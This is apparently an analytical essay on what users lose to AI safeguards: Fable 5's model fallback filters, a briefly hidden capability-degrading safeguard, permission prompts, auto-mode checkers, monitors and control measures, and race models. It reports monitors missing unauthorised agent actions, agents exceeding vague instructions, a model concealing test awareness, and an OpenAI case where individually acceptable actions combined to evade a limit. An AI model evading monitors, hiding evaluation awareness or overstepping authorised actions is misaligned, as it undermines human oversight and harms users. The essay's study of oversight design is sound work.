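Fable 5 is the largest public test of fallback so far, although its filters are misuse safeguards rather than control measures. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic added filters to the public version to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (training another model to copy Claude's abilities). When a filter flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the app notified the user.

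Anthropic deliberately made the biology filter broad, so it sent almost all biology requests, harmless or not, to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that the same research can often serve either medicine or weapons. The company said that waiting for a filter that better separated the two would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

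Anthropic's reason for launching early holds up fairly well, though it also had a commercial interest in doing so. The more precise filter arrived about two months after the launch. If Anthropic had waited for it, everyone would have used Opus 4.8 or another older model for everything in the meantime. Even a biologist whose every question went to Opus 4.8 got roughly the same answers as they would have during that delay. Mowshowitz made the same comparison in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writing that the practical alternative to getting Opus about 5% of the time was getting it all the time. The argument is less comforting for someone who paid for Fable expecting help with biology. Outsiders also cannot check whether Anthropic could have had a better filter ready by June.

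Complaints began almost at once. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported customers' accounts of the model refusing harmless questions. The filters blocked Mowshowitz only when he asked Fable about its own system card, and Opus 4.8 handled that job well. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

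By Anthropic's main figure, the launch safeguards caused this in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some secondary reports instead give a figure of 0.05% of queries. That figure does not appear in the launch announcement and may be a garbled version of Anthropic's estimate that a separate, hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The share of requests that a weaker model answers depends on how long fallbacks last as well as how many sessions have one. If every session has 20 requests, and one session in 20 has a single fallback that lasts for one request, the weaker model answers 0.25% of requests. But according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which describes the rules in late 2026, the conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback until the user switches back. If the fallback comes halfway through the session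 and the user never switches back, the weaker model answers about 2.5% of requests.

### How Anthropic narrowed the filters

The filters became stricter before they became more precise. On June 12, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users after the US government placed export controls on it. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new cybersecurity filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that the filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

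In August, Anthropic replaced the biology filter. Its staff rewrote the rules for which requests the filter should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, then asked experts for comments and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Someone whose questions about symptoms or lab results had triggered 20 fallbacks a month might now expect three. A later section discusses whether the change also weakened the safeguard.

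Professional biologists gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, described the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions are compatible if everyday questions caused most of the early fallbacks, in which case total fallbacks could drop by 85% with little change for professional biologists.

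Anthropic also reported that with Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity filter intervened about 60% less often in an average Claude Code session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Another part may have reversed the increase in July.

Fallback has some smaller drawbacks too. The filters read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. If the user switches back to Fable, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the filter again. Users can turn off automatic switching, but the conversation then pauses whenever a filter flags a request. Some customers also pay for both the blocked request and the answer that replaces it. Anthropic charges for biology requests that the filter stops before any answer appears, but not for cybersecurity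 requests stopped at that point.

### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which took effect without notifying users. It applied to requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Fable still answered these requests itself, but Anthropic made it less effective, for example by modifying the request or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

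The company disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, and critics objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, calling it "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, found it appalling that a company could limit his access to a leading model in this way. Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours and apologised, and a spokesperson said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change on June 11. Flagged requests of this kind would now go visibly to an Opus model, as flagged requests about biology do.

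Anthropic had hidden the safeguard partly to keep false blocks low. In a message to developers that Mowshowitz reprinted, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can target a narrower set of requests and make very few mistakes. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false blocks until the filter improved.

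The average user's loss looks small. With a gap of 20 points, weakening 0.03% of answers lowers the average by 0.006 points. If the visible version caught ten times as many requests, the average loss would still be 0.06 points. But a hidden safeguard makes everyone's answers harder to trust, because any disappointing answer might be deliberately weak and users can't find out whether it is. Mowshowitz argued that visibly passing ten times as many requests to a weaker model would do less damage than leaving a much larger group of users worried about theirs.

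This seems right for a practical reason too. Someone who knows that a weaker model answered can discount the answer, try another product or report the mistake. Anthropic uses such reports to improve its filters, so being open may reduce false blocks in the long run, even if it increases them at first.

### Which model were the testers testing?

Fallback also made it hard for independent organisations to measure what users were getting. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log but not in the answer itself, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Developers who connected to Fable directly got no answer to a flagged request unless they had turned fallback on. Separately, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to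 run its verified tests because Anthropic required everything users sent to Fable to be stored for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions on those terms.

Testers had to decide whether to count the answers from Opus. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, published scores both ways.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Flagged questions count as failures |
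|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

When flagged questions counted as failures, Fable's overall index fell by only 0.22 points, but its science score fell by almost 38. Someone who used Fable mainly for science would have learned very little from the overall index. Fallback can also be much better than refusal. Fable ranked second on the science test with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions, and 94th without those answers.

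The share of requests passed to the weaker model varied greatly by subject. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, the safeguards were triggered on about 35% of tasks. Vals AI reported a rate of nearly 100% for questions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions could still be accurate, because difficult science makes up a much larger share of tests for advanced models than of ordinary use.

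Agents' Last Exam also gives an idea of the gap. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus, but those tasks may have been harder or easier than the others.

A later comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has lighter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos. If the safeguards explain the whole difference, they lowered the score by 5.1 points, about 25 times the loss in the example at the start of this section. The cheaper Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so the safeguards would have removed more than half of the stronger model's lead over it. Chance could account for some of the difference, and the test probably triggers the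 cybersecurity filter more often than ordinary programming does.

### Routing at OpenAI

OpenAI used fallback in Codex before Fable 5 launched. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that automated monitors looked for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent high-risk requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

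At first, many of the checks applied to whole accounts. A programmer whose account was flagged could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity. If account checks move 1% of traffic to the weaker model and the gap between the models is 20 points, the average loss across all traffic is 0.2 points, but the flagged users lose the full 20. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, so a user with a flagged request would keep the stronger model for the rest of their work.

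Notices to users came late here too. When OpenAI wrote the page, only the latest test version of Codex's command-line program notified users of the switch, and OpenAI promised to add notices to the other versions of Codex within days. Until then, a programmer could easily have mistaken the weaker model's work for poor work by the stronger one.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. OpenAI thought this model would handle them better, so it did not intend the switch as a fallback to a weaker model. Some users still objected because they had chosen a particular model and valued its manner. Differences in test scores would not measure that kind of loss.

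### Would a control measure spread the loss differently?

Anthropic passes flagged requests to a model that is meant to be much less capable at the dangerous work. For AI control, the replacement has to be a trusted model, but the developer wants it to be as capable as possible.

Opus 4.8 might not have qualified as a more trusted model. In Anthropic's tests, it showed a similar level of misaligned behaviour to Mythos 5, so passing a request from Fable to Opus did little to reduce the risk of a model working against its user, except that a less capable model can do less harm. The system card rates the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models as very low, but higher than for the models before Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April. A developer that wanted a clearly more trusted replacement might have to use an older or smaller model and accept a wider gap in capability.

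A control measure could also send individual steps within a task to the weaker model. If it sent only the riskiest steps, such as deleting files or sending money, most people who give agents consequential work would lose a little, and biologists would lose no more than accountants.

A small average loss per step can, however, become a large loss on the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed. The strongest model succeeds 98% of the time on each of nine steps and 90% of the time on the harder tenth step. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole task about 75% of the time. If the product passes only the hard step to a trusted model that succeeds 60% of the time, the completion rate falls to about 50%. The basic sum, applied to steps, multiplies 10% of steps by a gap of 30 points and gives a loss of three points, far below the 25-point loss for a user who cares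 only about the finished task.

The result is much better if the risky steps are easy ones. If all ten steps have a success rate of 98% and the trusted model manages 95% on the one it takes over, completion falls from about 82% to 79%. Many risky actions probably are simple to carry out. Sending a payment, for example, takes little skill once the recipient and amount are known. Deciding whether the payment is right is harder, because the trusted model has to understand the work that came before it. How often the risky steps are also hard may therefore matter more to users than how many steps the product passes on, and the Fable figures cannot show how often that happens.

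Developers can more easily notify users about control measures than about filters aimed at users. Anthropic had to weigh openness against false blocks because the person reading the notice might be the one the filter was meant to stop. A control measure is aimed at the model, so a developer can usually tell the user that a weaker model took over a step without undermining the measure, provided the notice does not also reach the strong model. Users of such a product could reasonably expect to be told about every switch.

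### Will the gap widen?

The gap between the strongest model and the best trusted one depends on how quickly the strongest models improve and how long a developer needs before it trusts a new one. Suppose the strongest models gain 10 points a year on some test and the developer needs six months to trust a new model. The best trusted model is then about five points behind. If progress doubles to 20 points a year and the developer still needs six months, the gap grows to 10 points. If the developer also starts to need a full year, it grows to 20.

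The gap between a model and its weaker substitute can plausibly narrow or widen as new models are released. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, Anthropic measured 24.7% for Fable 5 and 29.0% for Opus 5, a difference that could be chance. Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6%, almost 24 points above Opus 5, which was taking over Fable's flagged biology requests. The real gap may be wider, because Anthropic ran the test with the safeguards on. Other models therefore completed any tasks that the safeguards flagged.

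Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested, because it might behave differently outside the test. Developers may therefore take longer to trust it. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports significant rates of such awareness, and says the model does not always mention it in its written reasoning.

In misuse safeguards, the gap between the strong models and their fallbacks has already grown. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2, but in late 2026 flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, as they had at the June launch. Fallback has also spread to less expensive models as they have improved. Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the more capable Opus 5.5 passes requests in areas such as virology and toxicology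 to Opus 5.

Better fallback models can narrow the gap. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, described it as better than Fable 5 at many tasks. On those tasks, users might have lost nothing when Opus 5 answered instead of Fable 5. Developers could likewise replace a trusted model with a newer one once they had enough evidence to trust it, for instance from tests that models cannot recognise or from better ways to read their internal activity. They could also give the trusted model more time to reason, or several attempts at a hard step, though any gain in quality would then require longer waits and more computing.

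Another remedy, available only for misuse safeguards, is to give vetted people fuller access to strong models. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, which helps the biologists and security researchers who lose most when a weaker model answers. Vetting users doesn't establish whether the model can be trusted, so a control measure would have to treat a verified scientist like everyone else.

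## What do users lose when an agent's actions are blocked or held for approval?

When a product blocks an agent's action or holds it for approval, the user may lose time, attention or the finished task. The work may stop altogether, whereas a request that falls back to a weaker model still gets an answer. Nearly all the evidence about these losses concerns programming agents, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them.

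### Approval by habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may take a particular action, according to Anthropic. Users who read every prompt closely would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the rate alone is not proof of carelessness. Anthropic had put the rate at 93% in March, which means rejections fell from 7% to 3% of prompts by August. This could be because the models improved or because users grew more tired.

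Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Anthropic sees the contrast with smaller prompts as a sign that people click through those by reflex. The comparison is loose, because people often reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. But it does show that the same users will read a request and push back when they can understand it and it comes at an important moment.

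Permission prompts often fail because users turn them off or get too little information from them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt might request permission to run a setup script without showing what the script would do.

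Some evidence also suggests that people scrutinize AI-written work less as they review more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared each reviewer's early and late reviews of AI-written changes to open-source software. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. Improvements in AI-written code may explain part of the rise, but the rise persisted after Yu and colleagues controlled for the date.

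*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers not to treat repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that users want the same decision made for them in future. People may click because they are tired or have a deadline.

### How users escape the prompts

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission checks, and that 62% of users have at some time either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The 25% is a better guide to how much work goes unchecked, because the 62% includes people who clicked once and went back to reviewing. Some of the sessions that bypassed the checks may have been fairly safe, since Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends doing so only inside isolated environments.

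Other users keep the prompts but write rules that exempt certain commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switch Codex to Full Access, which removes the sandbox, and a sizable minority who let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

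Users who turn on automatic approval may still be paying attention. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users turn it on more often than newer ones, but also interrupt the agent more often. Instead of approving every step, they may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which works only while they are watching.

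### People against the automatic check

To find out how much protection permission prompts give, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

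The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only six that auto mode allowed, so if both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943.

Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

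The sample is large enough that chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. A bigger doubt is whether the testers behaved realistically. They had no code of their own to lose and were paid to get through the session, so they probably took less care than someone working on a live company database. Anthropic also commissioned the study of its own product, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Each person saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a scare. The 89% doesn't measure false blocks, since a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

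Even so, more careful users would probably narrow the gap without closing it. Users three times as vigilant as the testers would still have caught only about 41%. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, accepted that the automatic check is better than constant approval. But he pointed out that it still let 11% of the commands through, and he asked for more independent confirmation.

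Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. The comparison excludes unflagged sessions, so it does not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

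A user who approved prompts by habit loses little safety by switching to an automatic check and avoids most of the interruptions. Someone who read every prompt loses more safety. In March, Anthropic itself called the switch "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

### From 720 interruptions to three

Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

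With manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone, or about one action in every 14. If each prompt took ten seconds to answer, that would be two hours in total, plus the time the agent waited while the user was away. Three stops in 10,000 actions is about one in 3,300.

The snapshot does not separate correct denials from false blocks. In OpenAI's closest measure, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that staff had approved in March 2026. The true rate of false blocks could be somewhat lower than the remaining 0.9%, because people who approve nearly everything will sometimes approve an action they should have denied. The figures also come from one company whose staff know the tool well, and a user with a badly configured sandbox would send many more routine actions to review.

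### Why small error rates matter

Auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4% adds up over a long task. With *n* checked actions and independent errors, the chance of at least one false block is:

1 − (1 − 0.004)<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance of at least one false block is 55% with 200 checked actions and 98% with 1,000. If every false block ended the session, most long tasks would fail.

An agent can try another route after a false block, so the block need not stop the task. Anthropic says this makes false blocks "survivable". If the agent recovers from nine in ten false blocks, the chance that a 200-action task has to stop for the user falls from 55% to about 8%. If it recovers from only four in seven, the proportion in the Codex snapshot, the chance is about 29%. Some of the seven denials in that snapshot were probably correct, so both figures are only rough guides.

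In practice, a checker's errors are unlikely to be independent. A checker that mistakes a company's own server for an outside one will probably do so every time the agent contacts it. Fewer tasks would then have any false blocks, but the affected tasks would have many and could reach the limits on repeated denials. If errors were independent, a 0.4% rate would produce three false blocks in a row about once in 16 million tries. A harmless session that reaches the limit has therefore almost certainly met a repeating mistake, which can be fixed by correcting the checker's settings once.

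Codex has similar limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent's current turn ends after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry. The reviewer still checks the retry and takes the user's approval into account, but it may deny the action again if the policy forbids it outright.

These figures do not measure what users lose when a blocked agent tries another route. Suppose a control wrongly stops an agent from uploading a report to a shared drive, so the agent saves it on the user's computer instead. The agent has recovered, but colleagues who expected the report will not find it. Unless the agent mentions the change, the user may not learn of the false block until someone complains.

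Company figures on denials rarely show how many were mistakes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a business software company, have included a denial since mid-May. The article presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But false blocks alone could produce the same 10% if the average session had about 26 checked actions and the 0.4% false-block rate applied. Someone would have to read the denials to determine how many were correct.

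### An independent test with very different rates

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, which produced far worse results. The check missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It also wrongly blocked 19.8% of the authorised actions (22 of 111, by the counts in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*).

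The test used 128 requests for maintenance work, which involved deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs, restarting services or clearing out leftover files. Each request had a clear purpose, but Ji and colleagues deliberately left the targets, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk vague. Claude took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the request authorised. About 37% of the 253 were edits to project files, which auto mode lets through without a check. Among the 160 actions it checked, auto mode allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

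Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workloads. Their test consisted almost entirely of close calls, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which would produce many more errors than ordinary work. Anthropic measured false blocks on ordinary work, most of which was plainly harmless.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a more specific cause in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The three agents attempted 143 actions that the test's answer key did not allow. In 132 of these cases, the rule they broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one request was to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer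 key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include that limit.

Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request saying which environment, owner and part of the project the agent could touch. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again, with and without the statement.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
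|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. Using a stronger model as the checker did not have the same effect. Misses stayed about the same or rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code, the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. Misses fell, but false blocks rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

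Users gained even more when the agents redid the tasks from the beginning with the limits stated. No agent attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

These results are somewhat uncertain because the Claude Code figures for misses rest on only 24 actions, and the checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three runs. The added statements also came from the answer key, so they were complete, but real users will forget things.

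The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode misses a plainly dangerous action, but it is a useful warning to people who give vague instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents given incomplete instructions tend to guess instead of stopping, and crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs. An automatic check can't enforce a limit the user hasn't stated. The user could enforce it when reviewing the action, because they know whose files should stay, but not if they are clicking by habit. The study of 1,053 testers could not have detected this advantage of human approval because its commands were clearly dangerous.

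Stating the limits also takes the user some effort, but writing a sentence at the start of a task, or a standing rule for all tasks, is much less work than answering dozens of approval prompts.

### Pausing a long session

Some harm becomes visible only over many steps. In one case at OpenAI, each of a model's actions could look acceptable on its own, but together they led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews long-running sessions as a whole. When it detects a possible attempt by the model to get around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

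A paused agent cannot try another way to do the task, so the loss depends on how soon the user responds. If an agent works unattended for seven hours overnight, and false alarms pause 5% of such runs at a random moment, the average loss is only about ten minutes a night. But on a night with a pause, the user loses an average of three and a half hours of the agent's work and may find in the morning that the results are not ready.

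OpenAI made the first version of the monitor conservative, then tuned it to interrupt less, which it says did not weaken the protection. In a replay of a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It did not report a false alarm rate. The monitored model was internal, and the OpenAI staff who used it could probably judge an alert better than most customers.

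### Does less interruption mean more work gets done?

Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, said he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., leaving three proposed code changes for him to review. If the agent had needed manual approval, it would probably have stopped at the first request after he went to bed.

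Anthropic reports that on its team and enterprise plans, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than people who do not. This is the most direct figure on output, but it comes from a period when users had to choose to turn auto mode on. The people who chose it were probably heavier users already, or had more work that an agent can do unattended. If they were already submitting 20% more changes than other users before they switched, auto mode would explain a gain of only about 4%.

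The number of changes is also an imperfect measure of output. An agent that runs all night can produce many small changes, and someone still has to review each one. A trial that randomly assigned users to the two modes would show how much of the 25% is due to the mode. Without such a trial, Anthropic could compare the same people before and after August 14, when auto mode became the default for many of them, though new models released around the same time could also affect the result.

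Even a reliable figure of this kind would leave out the loss in the quarter of sessions that used to start with permissions bypassed, because it would measure only the gain over manual approval. That loss is probably small, since error rates on ordinary work are low, but neither company has published a measurement of it.

### Shopping, email and other everyday tasks

This question now concerns many people besides programmers. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that subscribers to two of its individual plans would get its agent for everyday work in the ordinary chat product. In October, it began inviting some of them to try Claude Duet, which works across connected apps even when the user's devices are off. Duet asks for approval before certain actions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions*.

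Approval fatigue will probably affect consumers too wherever prompts are frequent, since people pay less attention to many kinds of repeated warnings. But many consumer tasks need few approvals. Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps* says that Claude checks with the user before it books, buys or reserves anything. Someone who has an agent make five purchases a week would see 260 approval requests in a year. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, a programmer approving by hand would see 260 requests in about 3,600 actions.

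The requests are also easier to judge. Most people can tell whether "two tickets for Saturday, £84" is what they wanted, but few can tell what an unfamiliar script will do. In this respect, purchases are more like the plans that Claude Code users reject 39% of the time than the commands they nearly always approve. The 13.6% from the tester study may therefore be too pessimistic an estimate for shopping. Email could be worse, because an agent that asks for approval on each of 50 replies a day would soon give its user the same problem programmers have.

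Programmers treat messages more cautiously than code. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager in charge of the tool set it not to approve emails or Slack messages automatically. People can usually undo a mistake in code by restoring an earlier version, which they can't do with a sent message. OpenAI still requires the user's approval before Codex operates another application on their computer, even when Auto-review handles the other approvals.

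False blocks may do more damage in consumer tasks than in programming, because the agent less often has another way to finish the task. A programming agent that cannot use one command can often use another. But if an agent is stopped from paying the only hotel with a free room, it has nothing else to try, and the room may be gone by the time the user sees the approval request.

The 0.4% rate is also unlikely to hold for consumer tasks. Yang and colleagues ran the three programming agents on simulated banking and Slack tasks, which are closer to what consumers do, and found that the checkers wrongly blocked about 12% of authorised actions for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code. An errand with five checked actions would have a 47% chance of at least one false block at the 12% rate, and about a 3% chance at 0.7%. Codex's rate may be lower partly because its checker is more lenient,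 since it also missed the most in the maintenance tasks. The banking and Slack tasks contained planted hostile instructions, and the checkers were designed for programming, so a checker built for shopping or email might well do better.

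## Would a company gain by dropping measures that its rivals keep?

A company that drops its control measures saves what they cost and may win customers from more cautious rivals. It also makes harm more likely, but other people bear much of that harm. An invented example with two companies shows how these effects combine.

Suppose control measures cost each company $20 million a year. A company that drops them while its rival keeps them takes $80 million of business from the rival, all of which we count as profit for simplicity. Dropping the measures also adds $500 million a year in expected harm (the cost of possible accidents multiplied by their probability). The company bears 10% of that, or $50 million, for example through refunds and lost customers. The table shows one company's yearly result in millions of dollars.

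| | Rival keeps control | Rival drops control |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps control | −20 | −100 |
| Company drops control | +30 | −50 |

The +30 is the $80 million of new business minus $50 million of harm. The −100 is the cost of control plus the business lost to the rival. Dropping control leaves the company $50 million better off whatever its rival does, so both companies drop it. Each then loses $50 million a year, instead of the $20 million it would have lost if both had kept control. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When both companies drop control, everyone else bears $900 million a year in expected harm.

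### What would reverse the result

Before counting harm, a company gains $100 million by dropping control measures, because it saves $20 million and either wins or avoids losing $80 million of business. If it bears 20% of the $500 million in harm, its share is $100 million, which cancels the gain. If it bears more than 20%, it does better to keep the measures whatever its rival does.

A company that bears less than 4% of the harm loses under $20 million from it. This is less than the cost of control, so the company would drop control even if it had no competitors. In this example, competition changes the company's decision only when its share of the harm is between 4% and 20%.

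The result also depends on how much business the company would win from its rival. If no customers switched, a company bearing 10% of the harm would save $20 million by dropping control measures but lose $50 million, so it would keep them. To gain by dropping them, it would have to win more than $30 million of business, which is 3% of the rival's sales if the rival sells $1 billion a year.

A rival can also respond by dropping its own measures. If it does so after a year, the first company gains $50 million in that year and loses $30 million in each later year, compared with both companies keeping their measures. It is still ahead overall two and a half years after its own cut. If the rival responds after a month, the first company gains about $4 million and loses it within the next two months. But a rival can respond that quickly only if it knows about the cut, and outsiders can rarely see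 whether a company has reduced its background monitoring.

### What models of safety races assume

The best-known model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also feel "enmity" towards each other, from 0 if they don't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

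If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each has to weigh a better chance of winning against a higher risk of disaster if it does win. Each team then chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them, and *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If the two teams learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because the leader cuts safety when its rival is close behind.

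The model fits consumer products poorly. Companies that sell assistants share a market, and one that falls behind this year can lead the next. Removing a check from a finished product also doesn't bring a company closer to a more powerful AI model, except by freeing some computing power for research.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes an argument that requires only a moderate advantage from being first, and it accepts that there may be none, since latecomers can learn from the leader. It argues that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, all gain a lot from cooperating, and all lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a company gains little by being the one that stops cooperating and loses little when others stop. The two companies in the example fall short on most of these conditions. A company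 that drops control alone gains $50 million, one that keeps it alone loses an extra $80 million, and if both drop it, each loses only $30 million.

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear much more of the cost of failures. In the example, that would mean raising the company's share of the cost from 10% to above 20%.

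Models from 2026 differ on whether a shared danger would make companies hold back. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that companies divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, those companies put a larger share into speed. If the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

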